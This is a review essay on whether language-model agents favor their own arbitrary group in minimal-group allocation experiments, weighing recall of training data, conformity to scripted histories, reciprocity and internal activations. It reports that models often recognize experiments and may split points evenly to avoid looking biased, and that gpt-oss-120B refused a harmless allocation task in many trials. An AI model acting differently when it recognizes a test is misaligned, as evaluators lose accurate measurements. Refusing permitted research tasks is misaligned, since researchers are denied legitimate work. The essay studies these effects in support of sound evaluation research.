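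The explanation comes from research on people, including *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022). Suppose a manager gives the first repair job to someone from group A, who does it well. Choosing group A again is reasonable each time on the evidence available, but a manager who always does so never finds out that group B is just as good, and so forms a false stereotype.

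Wu and colleagues tried several remedies. Most had little effect, but explicitly rewarding the models for exploration consistently made the assignments more equal. The same process could contribute to favoritism in repeated play if agents learn about their peers by dealing with them and can choose whom to deal with. Neither Lee's nor Chen's experiment would detect this, because Lee's random pairing prevents agents from avoiding a group, and Chen's agents divide points between one peer from each group in every round.

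## Is the model repeating a famous experiment?

Language models have almost certainly been trained on accounts of Tajfel's experiments, since textbooks, encyclopedias and lecture notes describe the Klee and Kandinsky groups and report that people favored their own. A model given a similar task could therefore reproduce the known result without having any tendency to take sides. No experiment has ruled this out, but training on these accounts is evidently not enough to produce favoritism, since some of the newest models split the points evenly.

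### Four explanations and what they predict

At least four things could lead an agent to give more to its own group.

| Explanation | When favoritism should appear | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the published experiment | The prompt names the experiment or closely resembles it | A task the model can't connect to the literature |
| Playing a human participant | The prompt asks the model to act as a person in a study | A role unrelated to people or studies |
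| Group disposition | The prompt assigns the agent to any group at all | Nothing short of removing the groups |
| Conformity to behavior in the prompt | The prompt shows group members favoring one another | An empty history, or one of equal treatment |

A group disposition is a standing tendency to favor whatever group the agent belongs to. This explanation makes the strongest prediction, which is that the agent will favor its own group even when the prompt doesn't name the experiment, show anyone else's favoritism or ask for favoritism.

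Conformity can't explain the label effect, because the prompts that measure the effect contain no history to conform to. The other three explanations can, and more than one may apply. For example, a model playing a human participant would probably draw on training text about participants.

Recall of the experiment and a disposition to favor one's own group would both come from training data. Recall requires a task that resembles the experiment, but a disposition could also affect an agent in other tasks, such as dividing a budget between its own department and another.

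### The data-leakage objection

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make the general case that models in such experiments may be recalling their training material. Data leakage means testing a model on material it saw in training. They criticized an experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues in which pairs of agents each picked a word, gaining 100 points if the words matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Whole populations of agents came to use the same word, and Flint Ashery and colleagues described this as the spontaneous emergence of a social convention.

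Barrie and Törnberg point out that the research literature already describes games like this and how they end. Agents would make the same choices whether they were developing a convention or reproducing what they had read about conventions, so we can't tell from their choices alone which they are doing.

Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to fourteen models, ten times each, and asked what theory the game resembled, what to do after a successful match and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and knew the best next move, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with unfamiliar symbols would help, because models would still recognize its structure. A completely new game would avoid the problem, but someone would have to invent one that still reveals something about human behavior.

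In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that recognizing a game does not prove that a model acts on that knowledge. They asked similar questions and found that every model's answers described a game with one partner. With one partner, the best plan is to stick with the first word that works. In a population, that plan would leave different pairs committed to different words, so it can't explain why the whole population agreed on one word.

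Flint Ashery and colleagues' best argument offers little help to minimal-group experiments. Any word will do in their game, so agents can't learn from the literature which one to choose, but Tajfel's experiment has a famous result. They accept that leakage may be a serious obstacle in the ultimatum game, which also has a well-known human result. In informal tests in early 2024, most models they asked about that game said they had based their choices on the literature. Chen's reply is better suited to minimal groups: agents follow a scripted history even when it reverses the textbook result.

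### How often models recognize an experiment

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, proposes six conditions that a simulation of human social behavior should meet. The conditions' initials spell PIMMUR.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, and not just to statistics from the researcher |
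| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents toward a result |
| Unawareness | Agents don't know the hypothesis or the design |
| Realism | Claims about human likeness rest on data from people, not on a theoretical model |

Not every principle suits a minimal-group experiment, which leaves out interaction on purpose. Unawareness is the principle that bears on recall.

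In the September 2026 revision, Zhou and colleagues applied the principles to 576 studies from 350 papers. They found that 91.1% broke at least one and only 2.4% clearly met all six. To test unawareness, they gave the studies' instructions to six recent models and asked each to infer the purpose. The models were correct in 65.2% of cases. The closest category to a minimal-group allocation is bargaining over a division, which includes ultimatum and dictator games. The models were correct about 95% of the time in this category, but it contains only 16 studies.

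In an earlier pilot with older models and 39 papers, the recognition rate was 50.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. The comparison is rough because the two samples of papers differ, but it is not surprising that newer models contain more knowledge of social psychology.

In Chen's experiments, several of the newest models ignored the label. They should have shown the most favoritism if recognizing the experiment simply led models to repeat the textbook result. But a model might also recognize the experiment and split the points evenly because it has learned that favoritism is the embarrassing answer. Recognition would then hide a bias that might appear in a less familiar setting.

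A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge otherwise, so Zhou and colleagues also reran some experiments with altered prompts. One tested balance theory, which predicts that relationships among three people settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt stated who was a friend or an enemy, 60.7% of the outcomes fit the theory, compared with 34.4% when agents had to work out the relationships from conversation.

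Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that models act out the theory when the prompt reveals it. But the altered version was also harder, and agents that misjudged who liked whom would produce fewer balanced outcomes whether or not they had learned the theory. A minimal-group experiment would have a similar problem if researchers hid its design by making the groups hard to identify.

### When people guess the hypothesis

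Psychologists have long worried that participants guess the purpose of an experiment and go along with it. Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) gave the classic account of "demand characteristics", the cues from which participants can infer what the experimenter hopes to find. Tajfel's booklets raise this worry because, as *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out, they give participants little to go on besides the contrast between the groups.

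Berkowitz (1994), in *Evidence that Subjects' Expectancies Confound Intergroup Bias in Tajfel's Minimal Group Paradigm*, tested whether subjects' expectations contaminate the usual measure of discrimination. Members of minimal groups divided money in three ways: trying to confirm what they believed the hypothesis to be, trying to disconfirm it, and following their own preferences. Berkowitz concluded that expectations do contaminate the measure.

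St. Claire and Turner (1982) had defended the experiment with a different test. They asked people who belonged to neither group to predict how group members would respond. If the booklet revealed the hypothesis, these outsiders should have predicted discrimination. They predicted fairer choices than real group members made, which suggests that something beyond the cues in the booklet caused the favoritism.

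This defense works only if the participants don't already know the result. St. Claire and Turner's outsiders had to guess it from the materials, but a language model's training data may include the result in hundreds of places. Economics students are a closer human comparison. Barrie and Törnberg cite research finding that these students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium that theory predicts in coordination games, and they call this a human form of data leakage.

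### Naming the experiment in the prompt

Joy Bose, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, has run the most direct test of recall. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, presents PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models. It varies three features of the prompt:

- Named prompts tell the model which experiment it is taking part in. Blind prompts present the same task as a routine exercise.
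- Textbook versions keep the famous details, in this case the Klee and Kandinsky groups. Invented versions keep the structure but use nonsense group names and a coin flip.
- The agent has no persona, a warm one that "values group harmony highly", or a skeptical one that is "comfortable disagreeing with others".

These features combine into twelve conditions, and the minimal-group experiment had 160 trials in each. Bose ran it on only one model, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The paper is a single-author preprint.

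In Bose's version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, five scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B's response depended on whether the prompt named the experiment. The model never went along with the peers under a blind prompt, but it did in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment.

Naming had a similar effect in an experiment on framing, where people tend to prefer a sure outcome when the options are described as gains and a gamble when described as losses. It had no effect on anchoring (letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate) or sunk cost (continuing a failing project because of what one has already spent). The table gives the results for textbook versions without a persona, except that the favoritism range also covers the warm persona.

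| Effect on gpt-oss-120B | Blind prompt | Named prompt | Bose's human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.000 | 0.833 | 0.37 |
| Framing | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.35 |
| Minimal-group favoritism | Not reported | 0.215–0.248 | 0.35 |

Bose writes that only blind prompts can test a claim about a standing disposition, so the favoritism index for blind prompts matters most for judging whether the model has a group disposition. The paper gives the index only for named prompts. The other experiments don't help us estimate the missing figure, because naming made a large difference in two of them and none in the other two. Bose has released all 41,904 trials, including the blind ones, so other researchers can calculate the index.

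### How much favoritism the named prompts produced

Bose's favoritism index is the favoritism score divided by the pool. With ten points to divide, an index between 0.215 and 0.248 means a lead of a little over two points. In the invented version, the index for the same two personas was between 0.134 and 0.146, a lead of about 1.4 points.

With a named textbook prompt, gpt-oss-120B favored its own group roughly as much as people do, but Bose's human baseline of about 0.35 makes the effect look weaker. Bose cites Tajfel's 1971 paper and the meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues for this baseline, but the meta-analysis measures favoritism in standard deviations, not as a share of the pool. On Bose's scale, the average choice in Brown's matrix with the constant total is between 0.13 and 0.22, and Bilancini and colleagues' participants scored about 0.25 when they could keep nothing for themselves.

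Between half and two thirds of the favoritism remained when invented content replaced the famous details, so favoritism can occur without recall of Klee and Kandinsky. But the prompt still included the experiment's name, and a model that has learned the usual result of minimal-group studies can reproduce it for groups with nonsense names.

The drop could come from removing a famous detail or from removing a shared taste, because Bose's textbook groups are based on a preference in painting and the invented groups on a coin flip. A better comparison would use a coin flip for both, or base the invented groups on a preference between invented painters. Bose also tested only one textbook scenario and one invented one, so something particular to either could account for the difference.

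Bose's named prompts also tell the model that it is a participant in a study, while the blind prompts describe a routine task. Even if the blind index were zero, we wouldn't know whether the named prompts led the model to recall Tajfel's result or to play the role of a human subject.

### What the personas changed

With the skeptical persona and a named prompt, the index fell to between 0.080 and 0.083. With the warm persona, it stayed in the same range as with no persona. The skeptical persona's sentence comes close to telling the agent not to go along with a group, so the drop may not reflect a difference in character. Bose treats the persona results as effects of these particular sentences and makes no claim about agreeableness as a trait.

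Another of Bose's experiments shows how completely such a sentence can determine an agent's behavior. A scripted peer made a burdensome request of the agent, sometimes after doing it a favor. Agents with the warm persona always agreed and agents with the skeptical one almost never did, whether or not the peer had done them a favor, so the experiment didn't measure reciprocity.

### Refusals

In many trials, gpt-oss-120B apologized and declined to divide the points. Bose attributes this to safety training, which is plausible because developers teach models not to discriminate between groups of people. The table shows how often the model declined.

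| Prompt | No persona | Warm persona | Skeptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, blind | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Textbook, named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented, blind | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Invented, named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

At first, Bose's software counted the refusals as unreadable answers because it searched for phrases with straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones. Other researchers who discard unreadable replies could be making the same mistake.

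Both personas made the model far more willing to allocate. A model playing a character may treat the task as fiction, or any assigned identity might have the same effect, and Bose does not settle which. Naming the experiment increased refusals for the textbook groups and reduced them for the invented ones. Bose suggests that the name made it clear the exercise with invented groups was harmless. Each change is about 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 even if all trials are treated as independent, so I would not rely much on the reversal.

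Refusals distort the favoritism index because it includes only the trials in which the model answered. Suppose that, under the named textbook prompt, the index is 0.23 both without a persona and with the warm persona. Without a persona, 23.8% of trials are missing. The index across all trials would be 0.18 if the model had split the points evenly in the missing ones, and 0.41 if it had given everything to its own group. With the warm persona, only 2.5% are missing, and the same two assumptions give 0.22 and 0.25. Two conditions with the same score could therefore differ widely in favoritism, in either direction.

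The missing trials are unlikely to be a random sample. The model might refuse when it would otherwise have favored its group, in which case the index understates the favoritism. The index overstates it if the model refuses for lack of a fair reason to prefer anyone, which might also happen.

Refusals don't seem to be the main reason the index drops from textbook to invented groups, at least with the warm persona, where few trials are missing from either version. Even if every refusal in the textbook version had gone entirely to the out-group and every refusal in the invented version entirely to the in-group, the textbook index would still be slightly higher (0.185 against 0.178, using the least favorable reported values). This calculation ignores sampling error and unreadable replies.

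The same persona would make the blind index easier to interpret, because the warm agent never refused the blind textbook task and so refusals don't distort its score. However, its persona mentions group harmony, so the skeptical agent's score would be a useful check.

### Tests still to run

Several fairly cheap experiments would help to separate the explanations. Bose proposes the first two.

- **A wrong name.** The prompt could describe the allocation as a study of anchoring. If favoritism depends on recall of Tajfel's result, it should fall. If any mention of a psychology study is enough, it should stay about the same.
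- **A persona without a personality.** Giving the agent only a name would show whether having an identity reduces refusals, or whether Bose's two descriptions did.
- **A name without a role.** The prompt could mention that the task resembles a minimal-group experiment without making the agent a participant. Another version could do the reverse.
- **A false finding.** The prompt could state that participants in this experiment usually favor the other group. An agent that then did so would be following its expectations about the result.
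- **A prediction.** Following St. Claire and Turner, the experimenter could ask the model in a separate call how a typical participant would divide the points. If predictions and allocations rose and fell together across many models, recall or role-playing would become more likely.
- **More models.** The label effect varied so widely among Chen's models that results from gpt-oss-120B alone say little about the rest.

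None of these fully answers Barrie and Törnberg, who argue that the problem may be intractable without strict control over the training data. A direct test would be to train two small models on the same text, but with everything about minimal groups removed for one of them. If both favored their own group equally, recall of the literature could not be the reason. The filtering would take a lot of work, because accounts of Tajfel's experiments appear in books on management, politics and education as well as psychology. A small model also might not show the effect at all.

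## Is it loyalty to a group or conformity to what the agent has seen?

On most models, the behavior recorded in an agent's log affects its allocations far more than its group label does, but a smaller preference for its own group remains when the log is empty. Chen concludes that these agents have no group disposition and only conform to what they have observed. The main evidence is a set of histories that Chen wrote instead of letting the agents produce them.

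### Six scripted histories

Each script covers ten rounds and takes the place of the log from live play.

- **Polarized:** each group favors its own members.
- **Egalitarian:** everyone splits the points five and five.
- **Counter-norm:** the agent's own group favors the other group.
- **Counter-reciprocal:** the groups are polarized, but one in-group peer gave the agent only 0 to 2 points every time, while one out-group peer gave it 8 to 10. The agent later has to choose between these two.
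- **Own only:** the polarized history, reduced to the agent's own past allocations.
- **Others only:** the polarized history, reduced to everyone else's allocations.

The agent then makes a costly allocation between two peers, one from each group. The prompt for this decision names the peers but not their groups, which the agent can look up in the log. The table shows the favoritism scores of five contrasting models.

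| Script | gpt-5.6-terra | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-6-astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarized | 8.96 | 5.97 | 1.06 | 5.61 | 0.83 |
| Egalitarian | 0.24 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Counter-norm | −9.01 | −5.04 | −0.83 | −6.72 | −3.23 |
| Counter-reciprocal | −8.85 | 4.31 | 0.64 | −7.51 | −4.02 |
| Own only | 6.33 | 5.07 | 1.48 | 0.23 | −0.28 |
| Others only | 8.43 | 4.21 | 0.77 | 4.96 | 0.65 |

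A score of −9.01 means gpt-5.6-terra gave the out-group peer at least nine of the ten points on average, although it could have kept them all. All fifteen OpenAI models and all three Claude models had negative scores under the counter-norm. After an egalitarian history, no model scored above 1.6. These results rule out a fixed loyalty, which would have led agents to favor their own group under all three norms.

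### Copying a group or repaying a peer

It is less clear that the agents were copying their group. A log records only allocations in which the agent took part, so whenever the agent saw a peer favor one side, the agent also gained or lost points. In the polarized history, the in-group peer had been generous to the agent and the out-group peer had not. An agent that ignored groups and gave more to whoever had given it more would favor the in-group peer. The same agent would split evenly after the egalitarian history, and after the counter-norm history it would favor the out-group peer if that peer had been more generous.

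In the counter-reciprocal script, an outsider has been generous and a member of the agent's own group has been stingy. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest (gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4-mini) gave more to the member of their own group.

Chen concludes that a personal record overrides the group norm in models that can track it. But the same result weakens the case for conformity. On gpt-5.6-terra, the counter-reciprocal score (−8.85) is almost identical to the counter-norm score (−9.01), even though the agent's group favored itself in one history and the opposing group in the other. With labels hidden, how two individuals had treated the agent could explain nearly everything terra did.

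Group labels changed the results when the final prompt showed them. Under the counter-reciprocal script, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4o scored −1.62 and −1.27 with labels hidden. Chen gives +0.5 and +1.4 with labels visible. These appear to be the new scores and, if so, put the stingy in-group peer slightly ahead. The claim that stronger models side with the individual therefore holds for all eleven only when the recipients' groups are hidden.

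Repaying individuals can't explain the favoritism toward newcomers in Chen's live societies, but an agent could still have judged from its own treatment, expecting more from a newcomer whose group had been generous to it. To separate this from copying, an experimenter could write a log in which the agent watches others divide points but never receives any. Chen comes closest in a test where agents watched members of their group mistreat another member. The onlookers' stated attachment to the group fell by about half as much as the victim's, so observation alone affected their questionnaire answers.

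### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

In live play, gpt-6-astra split the points evenly almost every time, but it favored its own group by 5.61 points after a polarized script. Chen attributes the difference to every agent opening the live games with an even split, which left no favoritism to follow.

The last two scripts support this account. Astra scored 0.23 when the log showed only its own supposed favoritism, and 4.96 when it showed only other agents' allocations. A group of only astra agents could therefore look impartial even though the same model showed favoritism in a mixed population, and an evaluation that tests a model only alongside copies of itself would miss this.

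Chen calls astra "a pure conformist", but it could equally be repaying good treatment. Under the counter-reciprocal script, it strongly favored the generous outsider despite the polarized norm. In another experiment, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed astra's group for five rounds. Astra then reported a stronger attachment to its group and changed how it treated the peers it knew, but its favoritism toward an in-group stranger stayed at 0.00. If astra had become loyal to the group itself, it should have favored the stranger.

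Claude Opus 5.5 favored the other group by 3.23 points when its own group had done so, but favored its own group by only 0.83 points after a polarized history. Chen describes this as copying generosity toward outsiders but not favoritism toward insiders. Repayment alone would not explain the difference, because the in-group peer in the polarized history had also been generous.

Opus seems to enter the experiment already reluctant to favor its own group, possibly because training taught it that doing so is unfair. This tendency is the opposite of the one Chen was looking for, and it does not fit the general conclusion that agents simply do what they have watched their group do. The evidence comes from eight societies in one preprint, and Opus was the only model that clearly behaved this way.

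### A pattern to continue

A language model is initially trained to predict how a text continues, so after reading a log with ten rounds of one-sided allocations, it might continue the pattern without regard to groups or norms. The results from the own-only script partly support this explanation. Thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models favored their group by more than 4.5 points when the log showed only their own past allocations. Those agents had no record of anyone else's behavior to copy and no favors to repay.

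Continuing a pattern may also explain the four smallest models' apparent preference for the group over the individual. The own-only script produced more favoritism than the others-only script in all four, but in only one of the eleven larger models. In a counter-reciprocal log, the agent's own past allocations presumably still favored its group. A small model that continued that pattern would give more to the stingy in-group peer without weighing group membership against reputation.

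A scripted history could also work as an implied instruction. If every participant has followed the same rule for ten rounds, a model trained to be helpful may infer that the experimenter expects it to follow the rule too. This explanation fits the larger models less well, since many of them broke with the polarized pattern to reward a generous outsider, and astra largely ignored its own supposed record.

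A control without groups would help distinguish loyalty from conformity. The experimenter could write a log in which everyone gives more to agents with odd-numbered names. If agents followed that pattern as readily as one based on groups, the history effect would reflect a general tendency to continue patterns in the prompt.

### When the group turns on the agent

Chen also tested loyalty more directly by having two members of the agent's own group target it for five rounds while the rest went along. Afterward, agents on all fifteen OpenAI models reported negative identification with their group. On twelve of the models, they also gave far fewer points to uninvolved members of the group. The agents mostly kept eight or nine of their ten points instead of giving them to the other group.

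Agents could also leave for a neutral third group by giving up three points. On fourteen of the fifteen models, between 92% and 100% of mistreated agents did so. On thirteen models, no agents in the control condition left.

Agents that had been treated well rarely accepted a free offer to join another group, even a richer one. None did on eight models, and at most 10% did on six others. Poor agents who stayed often explained that members had consistently returned their support, so their apparent loyalty may have been a response to that treatment. After a script moved agents to a new group, they favored strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one on fourteen models. Their preference was therefore not tied to one particular group, although a tendency to favor whichever group they currently belonged to would produce the same switch.

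A public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group worked best of the remedies Chen tried after the mistreatment. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, gpt-5.6-terra's favoritism toward its group was 2.3 points with no remedy, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. Chen sees this as evidence for conformity because the agent learns the group's norm from a reprimand. But the agent also learns that it belongs and can expect better treatment, so an account based on identity or expected returns would predict the same ranking.

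One of Chen's predictions failed. A member who won a prize and shared it with the group should have set an example of generosity, but the sharing hardly changed how agents treated other members. Chen suggests that agents infer a norm from repeated behavior rather than a single act. This is plausible but was not part of the original prediction.

### The label effect that remains

In the costly task, the label alone added about 2 points of favoritism on a typical model, even when agents had no history and so had never seen another agent act. This contradicts Chen's claim that agents favor their group "exactly when they have watched their group favor itself."

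A simple model shows how a label effect and conformity could work together. Suppose an agent's favoritism is

*f* = *d* + *c*·*o*,

where *o* is the favoritism it has observed, *c* is how strongly it follows what it observes, and *d* is the favoritism it shows with nothing to follow. In a society of such agents that starts without a history, favoritism begins at *d* and, if *c* is between 0 and 1, settles at *d*/(1 − *c*). With *d* = 2 and *c* = 0.75, it rises from 2 points to 8. With *d* = 0, it stays at zero however strongly the agents conform, as in astra's live games.

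In this model, conformity determines how much favoritism grows, but something else has to start it. The scripts are good evidence that *c* is large, whether agents are copying or repaying, but Chen's claim that there is no disposition is about *d*.

The scripts also give some evidence about *d*. An agent with a standing preference for its group should respond more strongly to a polarized history than to its opposite, because the preference adds to one effect and subtracts from the other. On ten of the fifteen OpenAI models, the two scores differed in size by less than half a point (6.42 and −6.44 on gpt-4.1, for example), which supports Chen. But the score after an egalitarian history was slightly positive on all fifteen models, averaging about 0.7 points.

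These scores are limited evidence about group loyalty because the labels were hidden. An agent disposed to favor a label may show little favoritism when it has to search the log to find out who has that label. A better test would show the agent the labels after an egalitarian history. If the label effect of roughly 2 points disappeared, that would mean observed norms can override the disposition, much as reminders of equality weaken favoritism in people. If the effect remained, even-handed behavior in the log would not be enough to remove it.

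Conformity can also depend on whether the peers share the model's group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested twelve open-weight models on questions with one correct answer after showing them the same wrong answer from seven peers. With no groups, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. After a single sentence assigned them to Group Blue, they switched 16.4% of the time when the peers were also Blue and 4.2% when the peers were Green. Swapping the colors gave nearly the same result.

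The models were almost four times as likely to follow a majority that shared their arbitrary label as one that didn't, though nobody in the prompt had favored anyone. When they reasoned step by step first, the rates were 8.0% and 4.8%, so much of the difference disappeared. Still, these results make it hard to treat conformity as an alternative to group bias, because the label partly determined whom the models followed. The models also learned their tendency to conform in training, just as they would have learned any tendency to favor their group.

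### How far the reversal answers the leakage objection

Chen argues that a model repeating the minimal-group literature would not favor the out-group just because its own group had done so. This is a good answer to the simplest data-leakage objection, that the model recognizes Tajfel's experiment and reproduces its result. If that were so, gpt-5.6-terra should have favored its own group after the counter-norm, or at least resisted the reversal.

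But the answer applies to the history effect, and recall of Tajfel's work is most likely to influence decisions made without a history. A model could draw on that work when the prompt gives it only a label, then follow the log when there is one. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about what causes the remaining label effect.

Barrie and Törnberg's objection also applies beyond one famous result. Training data contain much research on conformity, norms and reciprocity, including the finding that people often follow a majority. A model that gives points to outsiders after its group does so could be reproducing that research instead. Chen rightly claims to answer the objection only "for this construct".

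### "We are" and "They are"

Wang and colleagues think the favoritism in their matrices came from the text that models are trained on, which would make it a learned disposition. The best evidence that training text matters comes from a language experiment by Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024). In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, they had 77 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", collected 2,000 sentences from each, and used a separate model to classify the sentences as positive, neutral or negative.

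Of the 56 models that could complete the bare phrase, all but four wrote more positively about "we", and all but six wrote more negatively about "they". Overall, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "we", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher for "they". For example, if 30% of "They are" sentences were positive, about 45% of "We are" sentences would be. Human-written text from four training collections showed the same asymmetry, with the corresponding odds 68% and 70% higher.

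Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller set of text) on social media posts by US Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher for "they" than for "we". Afterward, these gaps were 361% and 550%. They also repeated the training on a small version of GPT-2 after removing the positive sentences about "we" and the negative ones about "they". The biases then stayed at about the level of the original model or fell below it.

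The removal experiment is strong evidence that training text can create or reduce "us and them" language. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) found similar asymmetries in Chinese models, and found that instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) often reduced the difference in sentiment. Hu and colleagues likewise found less bias in models that had been trained on human preferences. This matters because researchers generally run allocation experiments on models tuned in these ways, not on the raw text predictors that showed the most bias.

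Completing a sentence that begins "We are" is very different from dividing points, because the model does not belong to an assigned group and has nothing to give away. The asymmetry may reflect who writes such sentences, since companies and clubs use "we" to advertise themselves. One GPT-2 completion, "We are a group of talented young people", sounds more like promotional copy than rivalry.

Chen's experiments show that an agent's words and allocations can also diverge. After moving to a new group, most agents running on gpt-5.6-terra, o4-mini and gpt-5.2 still said they belonged with the old one but gave their points to strangers with the new label. Researchers could test whether words and allocations are connected by applying Hu and colleagues' method to a model that can follow allocation instructions. They would fine-tune one copy on partisan text and another on the same text without the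 one-sided sentences, then measure the label effect in both. A larger effect in the first copy would link the language to the allocation.

### Favoritism as expected reciprocity

Research on people suggests an explanation between loyalty and conformity. In 1999, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues proposed the theory of bounded generalized reciprocity, which holds that people treat a group as a system in which a favor to one member is eventually returned by another. In this theory, people help other members partly to keep a good reputation within the group, and favoritism is a by-product. They may do so by habit even in an experiment where no one can repay them.

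The theory predicts that favoritism depends on what the other person knows. Jin and Yamagishi (1997) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma, as described in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa et al., 2026). Participants cooperated more with in-group members than with out-group members when both players knew they shared a group, but not when only the participant knew.

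The same pattern appears when the other player has no decision to make. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* reports Yamagishi and Mifune's finding that favoritism in a dictator game disappeared when the recipient did not know the giver's group. *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game* describes the reverse case, where people strongly preferred to receive money from an in-group member only if they thought that person knew their group.

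Imagawa et al. measured expectations directly in a game where both players did best by cooperating, but a player who cooperated alone earned nothing. Their 287 participants cooperated with 78% of in-group partners, 71% of partners whose group they did not know and 66% of out-group partners. Participants' expectations about their partners followed the same order (81%, 71% and 67%). But they stated these expectations after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to justify their choices.

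Researchers still disagree about how much of human favoritism rests on such beliefs. In *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015) contrast these beliefs with preferences, which means caring more about how members of one's own group fare. They cite an experiment by Simpson that supports preferences and point out that Tajfel's matrices were meant to exclude direct reciprocity.

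Expected reciprocity would explain why agents treated well by a group are more generous to strangers with the same label, and why they withdraw when the group mistreats them. It could also explain why labels affect agents that have no history with the group, if models have learned from human text to expect better treatment from their own group. That disposition would be learned, but based on expectations rather than attachment.

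The theory fits other results less well. It predicts that people will treat the out-group like strangers. Most studies of people support this, although Imagawa et al. unexpectedly found less cooperation with the out-group. In Leng and Yuan's early games, GPT-4 was less generous to an out-group partner than when the prompt mentioned no groups. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, an arbitrary label's largest effect was also to reduce agreement with the out-group.

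Yamagishi and Mifune's experiment would be easy to repeat with agents. The experimenter would tell the agent in one prompt that the recipients know its group, and in another that they will never learn it. If the label effect disappeared with the second prompt, concern about reputation or expected returns would be a likely explanation. If it remained, a direct preference for the label or a response to the wording would be more likely. The experimenter could also ask the agent, in a separate call, how many points it expects each recipient to give it.

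### Looking inside the model

Behavior alone may not show whether a model has a group disposition, so some researchers examine its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. No published study appears to have done this for arbitrary labels in an allocation task. The closest work concerns biased language and hostility.

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) looks for the source of "us versus them" bias in four open models, two versions of GPT-2 and two Llama models. It reports that a small set of connections inside each model produces the bias, that the connections involved change after fine-tuning, and that altering them damages the model's other language abilities. If the bias shares connections with ordinary language ability, it will be hard to remove without side effects. The study does not establish that the same connections affect how an agent divides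 points.

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) used two minimal groups in a simulated town of 25 agents. The researchers repeatedly told some agents that the other group threatened their safety or traditions. To find an activation pattern for hostility, they subtracted the model's average activations during non-hostile responses from those during hostile ones. Adding this pattern to the model's activations as it responded to new encounters raised its average hostility rating from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale.

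Abdurahman and colleagues showed that researchers can find a pattern inside a model and use it to change how the model responds to another group. But their patterns represent threat and hostility, which involve much more than a meaningless group label. An agent can also give its own group more points without any hostility toward the other.

A similar experiment could compare activations when a recipient does and does not share the agent's label, with no history in the prompt. If a pattern found with Blue and Gold also appeared with Circle and Square, the model would have a general representation of "my group" rather than only an association with particular words. If adding or removing that pattern changed the allocation, this would show that the representation affects favoritism. Repeating the test with a polarized log would show whether the history effect also depends on the representation.
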